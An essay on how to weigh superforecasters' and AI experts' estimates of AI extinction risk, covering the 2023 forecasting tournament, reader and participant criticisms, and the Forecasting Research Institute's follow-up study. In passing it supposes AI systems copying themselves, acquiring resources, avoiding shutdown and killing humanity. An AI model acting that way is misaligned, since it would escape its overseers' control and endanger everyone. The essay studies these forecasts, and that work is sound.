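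The compromise depends on people saying which number they are giving. When someone announces a "p(doom)", it is usually unclear whether they have adjusted it for what others think. The compromise is also harder for a writer with a large audience, because some readers will take the 33% as advice about how worried to be and act on it.

### How far a reader at 30% would move

Both the size of the adjustment and the method matter a great deal. For example, a reader who starts at 30%, a little below Alexander, first combines the two groups' medians into one figure and then decides how much weight to give it. The table uses a weight of 20% for light deference and 80% for heavy deference, with the same kind of averaging at both steps.

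| Method | Combined figure for the two groups | Reader's new estimate, light deference | Reader's new estimate, heavy deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.69% | 24.3% | 7.4% |
| Geometric mean | 1.07% | 15.4% | 2.1% |

A reader who defers heavily, giving their own 30% forecast only a fifth of the weight, gets 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1.69%, or about 7.4%, from a weighted arithmetic average. Six of those 7.4 percentage points come from the reader's own forecast. A geometric average with the same weights gives 30^0.2 × 1.07^0.8, or about 2.1%, so the result depends greatly on which average the reader uses.

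The simple average makes sense for a reader who thinks their own reasoning has a 20% chance of being right and the groups' reasoning has an 80% chance. But it gives extreme forecasts a lot of influence. Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone adds ten percentage points to the average even with only a tenth of the weight. The geometric mean suits a reader who thinks everyone is making a rough guess at the same quantity and might be off by some multiple in either direction.

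If this reader uses simple averaging, deferring heavily to the superforecasters alone gives 6.3% and deferring heavily to the experts alone gives 8.4%, so the choice of group hardly matters. It matters much more with the geometric mean, which gives 0.9% and 4.8% respectively.

Alexander did update in the end. One reader thought he had updated by about the right amount, based on what had worked for that reader in prediction contests. Another said he should update much more.

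### What his readers replied

Several readers objected to the pilot analogy. One said that whether to defer to experts depends on how much expertise they have, how hard the task is and how good their track record is. This reader contrasted pilots, who land planes all the time, with the television stock-picker Jim Cramer, who surely knows more about the market than most viewers but whose picks, the reader said, do no better than chance. Another pointed out that only a few of the 30 to 40 million flights a year go wrong, while nobody has ever forecast an extinction and then found out whether they were right.

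That is a fair reason to trust the tournament less than a pilot, but a bad reason to trust oneself more. Someone who learns that professional stock-pickers can't beat the market shouldn't start picking stocks at home. The usual advice is to buy a bit of everything, and for AI risk the closest equivalent is to average many people's estimates. The same reader admitted that stock-pickers fail for a reason that doesn't apply to extinction forecasts. If a stock-picker were known to be good, other investors would copy the picks and the advantage would vanish.

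Other readers thought the experts had a stake in the answer. One was sarcastically "shocked, shocked" that people whose careers are tied to existential risk think a catastrophe is more likely than superforecasters do. This reader said the experts either entered the field because they were already worried or now need the income. The reader then partly retracted this, but still thought it was the simplest explanation for the gap.

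The first explanation, that people already worried about these risks chose to study them, is more convincing than the second, that experts were protecting their jobs. An expert protecting their job would have reason to exaggerate the risk they work on but little reason to exaggerate the others. But high forecasts for AI tended to go with high forecasts for the other risks, which suggests that these people were worried to begin with. That makes the experts an unrepresentative sample, but it doesn't show that their worry was unfounded, since some of them may have joined the field because the evidence persuaded them. Another reader noted that most people have an incentive to play down the risk, since anyone who accepts that it is large may feel obliged to change careers and lose prestige.

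A third group of readers rejected the idea that the participants hadn't understood the arguments for AI extinction. One said these arguments "aren't quantum physics", since they contain no long proofs and a ten-year-old can follow the story of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that destroys the world because its only goal is to make paperclips. In this reader's view, the participants knew the idea well and found it implausible. The reader added that the arguments for doom sounded to the other side just like the dumb arguments Alexander complained about.

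The team rationales partly support this reader, because their arguments about AI systems' motives show that at least some participants knew more than the paperclip story. But understanding a thought experiment is easier than judging whether real systems would behave that way, and the rationales can't show how many participants had thought hard about that. Like Alexander, Dickens assumes that people with very low forecasts don't understand the problem, though he wonders whether he is biased. Nuño Sempere replied to him with another explanation, that these people "disagree with the frame".

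One reader who sided with Alexander offered a better defence of ignoring the experts. He said he had been discussing AI with them for a decade, and they had all slowly and predictably raised their estimates of the danger. If a person can predict that the experts will say 10% in a few years, it makes little sense to adopt their 3% today. This would be a strong argument if the trend were general, but the experts he knew had spent ten years talking to someone worried about AI, and those conversations may have raised their estimates.

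## What participants and forum readers said for and against each group

In posing his dilemma, Alexander assumed that knowledgeable people had argued carefully for months and still given estimates far below his. In July and August 2023, some of those people commented under his post, on the Effective Altruism Forum, and on LessWrong, a discussion site where AI risk is a popular topic. Several said the debate had been much less careful than that, while others defended it. Readers who hadn't taken part added their own reasons for discounting one group or the other.

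### A debate spread over 59 questions

Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who found the sceptics' arguments as weak as Alexander did, wrote on LessWrong that he thought the first round of persuasion was fairly productive. But the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, and participants got very little out of them after the first couple of weeks.

McCluskey blamed the number of questions. There were 59, some with several deadlines, and the organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. He would have ignored most of the questions and argued about the points that divided people on AI, such as when AGI would become dangerous if its goals conflicted with ours, and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability.

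Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was another round of hype. McCluskey found this understandable, because someone who followed the field through headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, with human-level AI always predicted to be about 30 years away. He believed the industry had switched to underselling its progress, which he admitted was unusual, but he couldn't get the others to look closely enough to see why he believed it.

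He guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful AI would become. This difference seems to have mattered a lot in the tournament, where the median superforecaster gave a 2.75% chance that economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 25%. The early results count against the hype theory on this point. When the first questions came due, the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

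McCluskey's one clear success was with a forecaster who thought it was a mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the forecaster accepted that the problem might be solvable. He later introduced himself in the comments on Alexander's post, still a sceptic, and said causation was only a small part of his case. Before AI could wipe out humanity, he argued, someone would have to build AGI and then something far more capable. Robots would have to become good and cheap, governments and armies would have to hand over control, and the AI would have to kill everyone before anyone could respond. As a simple illustration, he said that lowering the chance of each of the twelve steps on his full list from 90% to 70% cuts the overall risk from about 30% to 1%.

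The arithmetic is right. Twelve steps at 90% each give 0.9¹² = 28%, and twelve at 70% give 0.7¹² = 1.4%, so two people who disagree only mildly about each step can reach final figures that differ by a factor of 20. Resolving one disagreement barely narrows that gap. If McCluskey had persuaded him to go from 70% to 90% on robots, his final figure would have risen from 1.4% to 1.8%.

The weakness of this method is that it treats every step as necessary. An AI that could design a pandemic might not need good robots everywhere or the consent of every government. The forecaster conceded that there could be some risk even if a particular step didn't happen. The steps also affect one another, since cheap robots would probably be easier to make in a world that already had vastly superhuman AI.

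Damien Laird, another participant, thought the format was part of the problem. He'd had many conversations in which both people changed their minds, but he wasn't sure that had ever happened in a comment thread where people reply at different times. He kept wanting to set up calls so that people could examine each other's assumptions. McCluskey, who dealt with him during the tournament, wrote elsewhere that Laird seemed more competent and diligent than most superforecasters.

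Other participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement said they got tired. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. He often waited more than a week for feedback, and by then he had forgotten his reasoning. He had a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous, whose notes were hard to follow, and he thought teams of three to five would have worked better. Another said that by the time superforecasters and experts met, they had been working on the tournament for months and the organisers no longer required them to post. Under Alexander's post, one participant said that only about a fifth of his group was still discussing anything after the first round, and that many questions had two or three people answering. A user called sclmlw disagreed and said that most of the best discussions came late.

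These accounts weaken Alexander's joke about following the participants' example. If many participants were too tired to read the other side's notes, their refusal to update is poor evidence that the other side didn't deserve to be believed. Fatigue can't fully explain the refusal, though, since even the most active participants hardly changed their forecasts.

### Careless answers and how far they could move the median

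The harshest complaints were about the quality of the superforecasters. The user magic9mushroom had apparently been classed as a superforecaster but denied deserving the title. One member of magic9mushroom's group said humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. The group's discussion was barely better than an ordinary internet argument, and only about a third of the members joined it.

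Dogiv, who was in Laird's group, reported "a shocking number of really dumb answers". Some people gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. One forecaster, asked how many future humans would ever live, gave a number below 100. Another participant, Sergio, had seen equally baffling answers and concluded that the organisers hadn't been very strict in selecting superforecasters.

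Anyone could express an interest in taking part. *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which Phil Tetlock's research team published under the study's earlier name, asked people for an email address so the team could send them more information. The organisers screened applicants afterwards, but some unlikely people got through. A user called Jacob, who says he is neither an academic nor a superforecaster nor qualified in any way, applied after seeing the tournament mentioned on Alexander's blog. He put a lot of thought into the first round, lost interest when nobody in his team discussed anything, and asked to withdraw. A software engineer who found the tournament the same way was surprised to get in. He knew he wasn't a superforecaster, so he guessed that the organisers had counted him as an expert.

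The engineer's guess suggests that participants didn't always know which group they were in. The early teams contained only superforecasters or only experts, so if the organisers counted magic9mushroom as an expert, the team with the theological forecaster in magic9mushroom's story may have been made up of experts.

Other participants had a better experience. One said that several people in his team wrote detailed, well-supported rationales and that most of the rest made an acceptable effort. He said his team had talked a lot about AI without changing people's minds. Not all the superforecasters were new to the subject either. One who wrote in to defend low forecasts had a PhD in machine learning.

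Perhaps fifteen or twenty of the 169 participants left comments like these, and people who were annoyed by the tournament had more reason to comment than people who thought it was fine. The comments are good evidence that some answers were absurd and that some teams went quiet, but not of how common either problem was.

But a few careless answers can't explain why the superforecasters' median was so far below the AI experts'. Suppose ten of the 88 superforecasters typed zero for AI extinction without thinking. If their answers were removed, the new median would be the answer that used to be at about the 56th percentile. Since the 75th percentile was only 1%, the new median would still be below 1%. Raising it to 1% would require removing the lowest 44 answers, half the group, and it would still be only a third of the AI experts' median. A mistake that most superforecasters shared, such as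 dismissing AI progress as hype, could explain the gap.

Dogiv had put the risk of AI extinction at 22% during the tournament and later said it would now be higher, probably in the 30s. The results hardly affected this estimate. Dogiv had a better reason than Alexander for ignoring them, having watched some participants produce their numbers. But Dogiv had mostly seen one team, and bad reasoning by some people who gave low forecasts is weak support for an estimate seven times the AI experts' median.

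### Whether a good record covers small probabilities

Another objection applies even if the superforecasters were good at ordinary questions. A commenter who had managed a superforecaster in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's earlier forecasting tournament, said this person often gave a 0% chance to things that could realistically happen. The commenter argued that the Brier score doesn't penalize this habit enough. By the commenter's estimate, someone who rounds every 10% chance down to zero has a 50% chance of getting through ten questions without any of the events happening. The correct figure is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

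The problem is worse for probabilities as low as those people gave for AI. Suppose Hana and Ivo forecast 20 unrelated events, each with a 3% chance of happening. Hana correctly says 3% every time, and Ivo says 0.38%. There is a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) that none of the events happens, in which case Ivo gets the better score even though his forecasts were too low by a factor of about eight.

The superforecasters' records therefore show little about whether their 0.38% forecast should have been 3%. Judging forecasters by such records may even favour people who are too quick to say that something won't happen, and six of the seven participants who put AI extinction at exactly zero were superforecasters. This is a reason to give their records less weight, but it doesn't show that their forecasts were too low. Most of the AI experts had no comparable record at all.

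One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement looked for other forecasters with good records. Alexander had named several strong performers in his own forecasting contests, including the prediction website Metaculus, a forecasting group called Samotsvety and, more tentatively, the forecaster Peter Wildeford. All three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, so a reader can respect forecasting records without accepting the superforecasters' 0.38%. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny, that the forecasters' social circles could explain the pattern, and that he might have noticed it because he was worried about AI himself.

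### Where the experts came from

Criticism of the experts was mainly about who they were. The organisers recruited them by contacting university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. They chose 80 experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate, while 15 were generalists on long-run risks. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

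Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members think AI is among the greatest threats to humanity. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. Forum readers therefore argued that the tournament had drawn too many experts from one community, whose members read the same books and might share the same mistakes. If so, the experts' median would reflect the views of worried AI experts much more than those of AI experts in general. Surveys can have a similar problem, since people who worry about AI may be more likely to reply.

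How much this matters depends on what the other experts said. Suppose 12 of the 29 AI experts (about 42%) who answered the extinction question had been to a meetup. In the most extreme case, those 12 gave the highest answers, and the median of the other 17 would be the ninth-lowest of the original 29. That is just above the 25th percentile, which was 0.25%, so the gap between the groups could disappear. If the 12 were instead spread evenly through the ranking, leaving them out would change nothing. A reader can't tell from the 42% alone which case is closer to the truth.

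According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter thought this might help explain why the groups disagreed. Superforecasters already think of themselves as people who spend months on forecasting tournaments, but for an expert it's a strange thing to do with spare time. The experts who agree to it are therefore likely to be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone.

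The commenter suggested giving participants personality tests, and predicted that those most worried about AI would score highest for openness and be more prone to anxiety. Another proposed test was to recruit a third group as busy as the experts, such as academics working on unrelated subjects. They too might be more worried than average if only the adventurous ones agreed to take part.

The dropout rates don't support this theory very well, because busy people leave long projects for many reasons and participants on both sides found the tournament exhausting. Even if the theory is right, openness to strange ideas helps people accept true ones as well as false ones.

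The dropouts matter more for judging what the months of debate can show. If AI experts left at the same rate as other experts, only about 16 of the 32 stayed to the end. The median extinction forecast includes 29 of the 32, so it probably counts some who missed part of the debate. If half of the AI experts stopped arguing, the superforecasters are unlikely to have heard and rejected the best case those experts could make.

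One participant agreed with McCluskey that the debate was shallow but blamed the people worried about AI. He found that most of them had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with critics such as Quintin Pope, who wrote a long reply to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that AI will kill everyone. His complaint wasn't about the 32 AI experts as a group, since people in either group could be worried. He and McCluskey, who complained that the sceptics wouldn't look closely at AI progress, could both be right.

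A biology expert admitted that on the AI questions he "just went with what everyone else was predicting". That is a good reason to prefer the AI experts' median of 3%, which his answers wouldn't affect, to a figure that pools every kind of expert. If others did the same, the pooled figure counts some people's opinions twice.

### Whether earlier numbers pulled the forecasts up or down

The institute's public survey looked like an extreme case of anchoring, in which a number people have just seen influences the number they then give. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, said the respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% when they answered in percentages but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds, which is 750,000 times lower.

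Each version also came with its own examples of probabilities, and those in the odds version were very unlikely events, so either the format or the examples could have caused the low answers. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which mattered more. One thought the format would have a large effect by itself, because people usually see odds for lotteries and percentages for things like elections. Another thought the examples mattered more and proposed an experiment that swapped them. People answering in percentages would see rare events, such as the 0.0003% lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, while people answering in odds would see common ones, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If the answers in odds were still tiny, the format would be the cause.

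The institute employee who expected a smaller effect on tournament participants also said that researchers had hardly studied how people forecast very low probabilities, and that the institute had started a project to study this. The reader who had raised the problem imagined a case in which asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of a thousand and the experts' by ten thousand.

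In that imaginary case, the superforecasters' median would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 263,000 and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 333,000, making the experts slightly less worried than the superforecasters. Nothing suggests that the effect was that large, but the gap between the groups could depend on the format if one group is more sensitive to it than the other.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that anchoring had affected the experts in another way. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk. Four were exactly 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The reader doubted that the experts had ended up near 5% by coincidence. He thought they were subconsciously afraid to stray far from it, while superforecasters were better at resisting its influence and at noticing that most of the estimates came from one community.

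The results don't fully fit the theory. The experts' median was 3%, not 5%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, a wider spread than one would expect if a single number had strongly influenced them. The superforecasters had the same list and ended up at 0.38%, so the theory holds only if the number influenced them much less than it influenced the experts, which nobody had tested.

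A participant thought the experts would have given similar answers without the list, because they came from much the same crowd as the people who made the earlier estimates. He did remember some people deferring to published figures, though. He thought about an eighth of his group had put their own numbers into the model from Joe Carlsmith's report, which multiplies the probabilities of several steps. He suspected that models like this tend to produce answers around 5%, because people who can't properly imagine a step give it a probability too close to 50%. For example, six steps at 60% each come to 4.7%. The forecaster with the twelve steps used the same kind of multiplication to defend a much lower number, so the method's reliability depends on the choice of steps.

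Dogiv thought the anchors had instead pulled forecasts down. The question documents mentioned Toby Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's estimate, and Dogiv suspected that many participants took these to be the "doomer" position and didn't want to look even crazier by going higher. If so, the experts' 3% understates what they privately believed. But a quarter of the AI experts answered 12% or more, so the 10% figure didn't keep them from going higher. It could still have led someone who privately believed 40% to write 15%.

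Commentators can't use the same list to show both that the experts' median was too high and that it was too low. To test how the list affected the median, the organisers would have had to give some experts a list of high estimates, some a list of low ones and some no list, and compare their answers.

### Knowing about AI and knowing about conflict

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum also argued about what sort of knowledge the question called for. A defender of the superforecasters pointed out that they had beaten CIA analysts on geopolitical questions, even though the analysts were experts in geopolitics. The defender credited this to the superforecasters' skill at combining other people's opinions, including those of experts. The superforecasters had also seen the surveys of AI experts, the defender argued, so a reader who thinks they were wrong about AI needs to explain why those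 surveys didn't persuade them.

Another reader replied that expertise helps forecasters more in AI than in geopolitics. Most people grow up with news about wars and elections and have a passable idea of how they work, but until recently few people knew much about AI. Geopolitical events also have precedents. A superforecaster can estimate whether a ceasefire will last six months by looking up how long others lasted, and can do this as well as a diplomat. There is no precedent for a species building something smarter than itself. AI is also highly technical, and the systems in question don't exist yet.

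The defender answered that human extinction is partly a geopolitical question, because AI could kill everyone only if humanity lost some kind of struggle. Someone who builds language models knows about software but has no special knowledge of wars or future weapons. The defender would take such a person seriously on what AI will be able to do, but not on whether it could build tiny machines that conquer the planet in a month.

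Some superforecasters gave practical arguments for this view under Alexander's post. The one with the PhD in machine learning argued that even if all the world's governments cooperated to exterminate humanity, they wouldn't have the tools, because there aren't enough nuclear weapons and it is hard to make a disease both as deadly as Ebola and as contagious as a cold. An AI would also need people to keep the power stations running until it could do so itself, and society adopts new technology slowly. Personal computers, for example, took decades to show up in productivity statistics.

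Another superforecaster made the common argument that people in remote places could survive, and added that billionaires in bunkers could too. He still agreed with the experts' 3% after allowing for methods of killing that nobody has thought of yet, but he didn't think a higher number was justified.

The argument from logistics is weakest where he allows for unknown methods. The superforecasters were mostly describing what present-day weapons can do, and the worry is that a superhuman AI would invent others. AI experts may have a better idea of whether it could, but they aren't weapons experts. The tournament also included 24 specialists in biological and nuclear risks, who probably knew more about killing large numbers of people than either group the forum readers were arguing about.

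A reader could trust each group on the part it seems to know best. The AI experts' median for catastrophe was 12%, and the superforecasters' median for extinction was 18% of their median for catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a 2.1% chance of extinction. Using the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe and the experts' 25% for the share that ends in extinction gives 0.5%. Both figures are rough, but the result depends mostly on whose forecast for catastrophe the reader uses, and making that forecast requires knowledge of both how capable AI will become and how well people would fight back.

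## The institute's follow-up study and Ezra Karger's answer, 2024

One way to test the complaints about tired participants and shallow debate is to have a few people who disagree strongly about AI discuss little else for two months, and see whether they still disagree. The institute had already tried this in April and May 2023, before it published the tournament's results. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. Rosenberg, the lead author, runs the institute with Karger and Tetlock.

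### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had taken part in the tournament. Each had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the institute or other participants by reasoning well and being easy to work with.

For the other side, the institute wanted 11 people who would probably put the risk above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew about AI. Several of these "concerned" participants also had good forecasting records on short-term questions.

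The institute had therefore chosen the two sides for their disagreement. The AI experts' median in the tournament was 3%, so the concerned side's starting median of 25% is not an estimate of what AI experts believe.

The question was also slightly different. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

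The study's format addressed several complaints about the tournament. McCluskey had wanted fewer topics, and the study covered only one. It also included the calls Laird had wanted. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with AI-risk experts, including one from DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

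They still hardly moved:

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics (11) | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned (11) | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The sceptics' arguments explain little of this fall. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned something that sounds like an argument from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four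 lowered them.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

Alexander had suspected that many tournament participants hadn't really come across the arguments for AI extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues quote him and present their study as partly a test of such criticisms, although his post appeared in July 2023, after the study had ended.

At the end of the project, the sceptics and the concerned participants listed the best arguments for each side. Each group's account of the other's case mostly matched what the other group wrote itself. One sceptic, writing as an irritated opponent, complained about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

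But the sceptics' summary did leave out the first argument on the concerned side's list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right, some of them unlikely. Alex Lawsen, a participant, pointed out the omission in the comments on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the Effective Altruism Forum post in which the Forecasting Research Institute, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) announced the study.

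Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against ignorance and low effort "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, because there were only 22 participants and being able to list an argument isn't the same as having weighed it properly, as the authors acknowledge. Still, anyone who thinks superforecasters gave low numbers because they didn't know the arguments has to explain why 80 hours of reading and discussion made so little difference to these nine.

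### What they expected to learn by 2030

If the two sides disagreed mainly about the next few years, events would soon show which was right. The institute therefore looked for "cruxes", short-term questions whose answers would change people's minds about the long-term risk. Participants and staff suggested about 250. For the most promising, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

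The best crux for bringing the sides together was about METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The authors work through the answers of a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

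| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave a yes a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The authors combine these into about 22%, so the expected gap after 2030 is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than before. The authors measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at about 5%.

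A yes would push Blake and Yael further apart. The question narrows the expected gap between them only because a no is more likely and would reassure Yael. The median sceptic would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, but thought a yes had only a 1% chance.

The sceptics' low starting point also limited how much they could expect any crux to change their forecasts. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% can't also expect to become worried later. A 10% chance of ending up at 1% would already account for the whole 0.1%, even if the estimate fell to zero otherwise. The weakness of the cruxes therefore shows that the sceptics didn't expect to see evidence that would alarm them, not that evidence from the 2020s will be useless.

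People are also not very good at predicting what will change their minds. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts, yet some of them lowered their forecasts substantially during the study because of increased attention from policymakers.

### Whose change of mind would matter

Two of the cruxes were about other people's opinions, and they show whose judgment the participants trusted. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried about AI by 2030. The median sceptic's forecast would move to 1% if they did and 0.02% if they didn't.

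The concerned participants gave more weight to the views of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If at least three of five named researchers halved their risk estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's forecast would drop to 6%. Otherwise, it would rise to about 32%. Of the nine sceptics who answered this question, seven wouldn't change their forecasts. One of them explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

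Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple deference. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen evidence that would persuade you too. But the problem remains, since each side mostly trusted the reasoning of people who already agreed with it. The distrust wasn't quite equal, because superforecasters had some influence on both sides. The median concerned participant's forecast would move to 28% if superforecasters became more worried and to about 17% if they didn't.

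### Agreement about the next thousand years

The two sides agreed more than their headline forecasts suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The two groups also gave similar answers about a broad set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

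| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned participants expected the danger to come this century if it came at all, while the sceptics spread the risk over a thousand years. The median concerned participant expected that by 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought some important tasks would need people for a long time yet, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

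This fits the survey after the tournament, in which superforecasters' estimates rose when the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200. But the agreement comes partly from combining very different outcomes. On the narrower question of whether AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, the medians were 12% and 0.02%. And if forecasts for 2100 are hard to trust, forecasts for 3023 are even less reliable.

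### How much evidence an unprecedented event needs

The researchers concluded that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out within 77 years. The concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans could go on living safely alongside something much smarter than themselves, given that so many large animals had died out after humans arrived.

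A concerned participant called Teshi described the two habits of thought as "default-success" and "default-failure". A sceptic, like the forecaster with the twelve steps, lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies their probabilities. A concerned forecaster does the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If each list has five items, each with a 50% chance, the sceptic gets about a 3% chance of extinction (0.5⁵), while the concerned forecaster gets about a 3% chance of survival and so a 97% chance of extinction. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and more facts about AI won't settle the disagreement unless they show which list is the right one to make.

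The sceptics also wanted to see AI systems behave dangerously in the real world before worrying much, while the concerned participants were more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments. David Mathers, a superforecaster who had worked on the original tournament, questioned in the forum comments whether this was a difference in worldview. If the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI, he wrote, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts among the sceptics, had a kinder explanation. Nothing like AI extinction has ever happened, he argued, so anyone who predicts it has to explain why the future will differ from the past, whereas a sceptic can point to history.

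The study can't distinguish between them, because it covered only one topic. The researchers want to know whether the same people would weigh theory and precedent the same way in other debates.

### The objection that the institute chose sceptics for their scepticism

Mathers still thought the result was bad news for the concerned side. He argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one can't persuade careful people with good forecasting records after many hours of study, it probably isn't strong enough to be an exception. He didn't claim that the superforecasters' number was right, and he thought even a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would justify far more spending on AI safety.

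Lawsen replied that these weren't typical superforecasters. The institute had picked them for their low estimates, and failing to convince them is very different from failing to convince superforecasters chosen at random. Mathers conceded the point but said that the superforecasters in the tournament, who weren't picked for scepticism, hadn't been persuaded either. Sanders added that the sceptics could have raised their low initial estimates by a few points as they found flaws in their early thinking, but they didn't.

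Lawsen's objection rules out treating 0.12% as the number superforecasters in general would reach after 80 hours of study, since a superforecaster who had said 5% couldn't have joined the sceptics. But most superforecasters in the tournament would have met the cut-off, because only about a quarter had put AI extinction at 1% or more.

The objection is a weaker defence of the theory that superforecasters gave low numbers out of ignorance. If that theory is right, people with low forecasts should be the most likely to raise them when someone explains the arguments. But the sceptics had also kept their low forecasts through a tournament spent arguing about AI. A superforecaster who had moved from 0.5% to 2% during the tournament would not have been selected, so the institute may have ended up with the ones who were hardest to persuade. To find out, it would have had to put a random group of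 superforecasters through the same programme.

### What Karger said about whom to trust

In September 2024 Luisa Rodriguez put the question to Karger on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *#200*). Rodriguez admitted that before the tournament she would have favoured the superforecasters, but when she saw that their numbers were lower than hers, she wanted to give the experts more weight. She found this "strange and yucky", and she was right to be suspicious, because people who choose an authority for agreeing with them are still relying on their own judgement.

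She asked which group Karger had wanted to give more weight before he saw the results. He didn't name one or give any weights, and said that the tournament hadn't much affected his own views on these risks, which he held quite strongly. He cited the superforecasters' short-range record in their favor, and said the experts may be the better guide if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it. He also warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two medians, because both groups could be wrong in the same direction.

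He gave two reasons why they might be. One was who had taken part. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them, which would make the tournament's experts less worried than experts in general. (Forum readers had suspected the opposite.) This didn't concern him much, because the experts' forecasts were close to those in earlier surveys. Three superforecasters had also told him that they wouldn't take part because they thought the risks weren't real. If both effects occurred, the gap between the groups is wider than the tournament found. Three people would hardly matter, since adding three zeros to 88 answers moves the median down by less than two places in the ranking, but others may have stayed away without telling him.

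His other reason was that researchers know little about how well people forecast unlikely events. Most of the evidence about good forecasting comes from questions where the right answer is between 20% and 80%. Records can't supply the missing evidence, because very unlikely events almost never happen. People may be unable to tell a 1% chance from a one-in-a-million chance, and Karger said that if so, the true risk could be lower than either group thinks.

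The groups did agree on the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, which both put at about 0.004%. Karger took this as evidence that experts don't just give higher numbers for everything. It's a fair point, but scientists have published estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and there is nothing similar to look up for AI.

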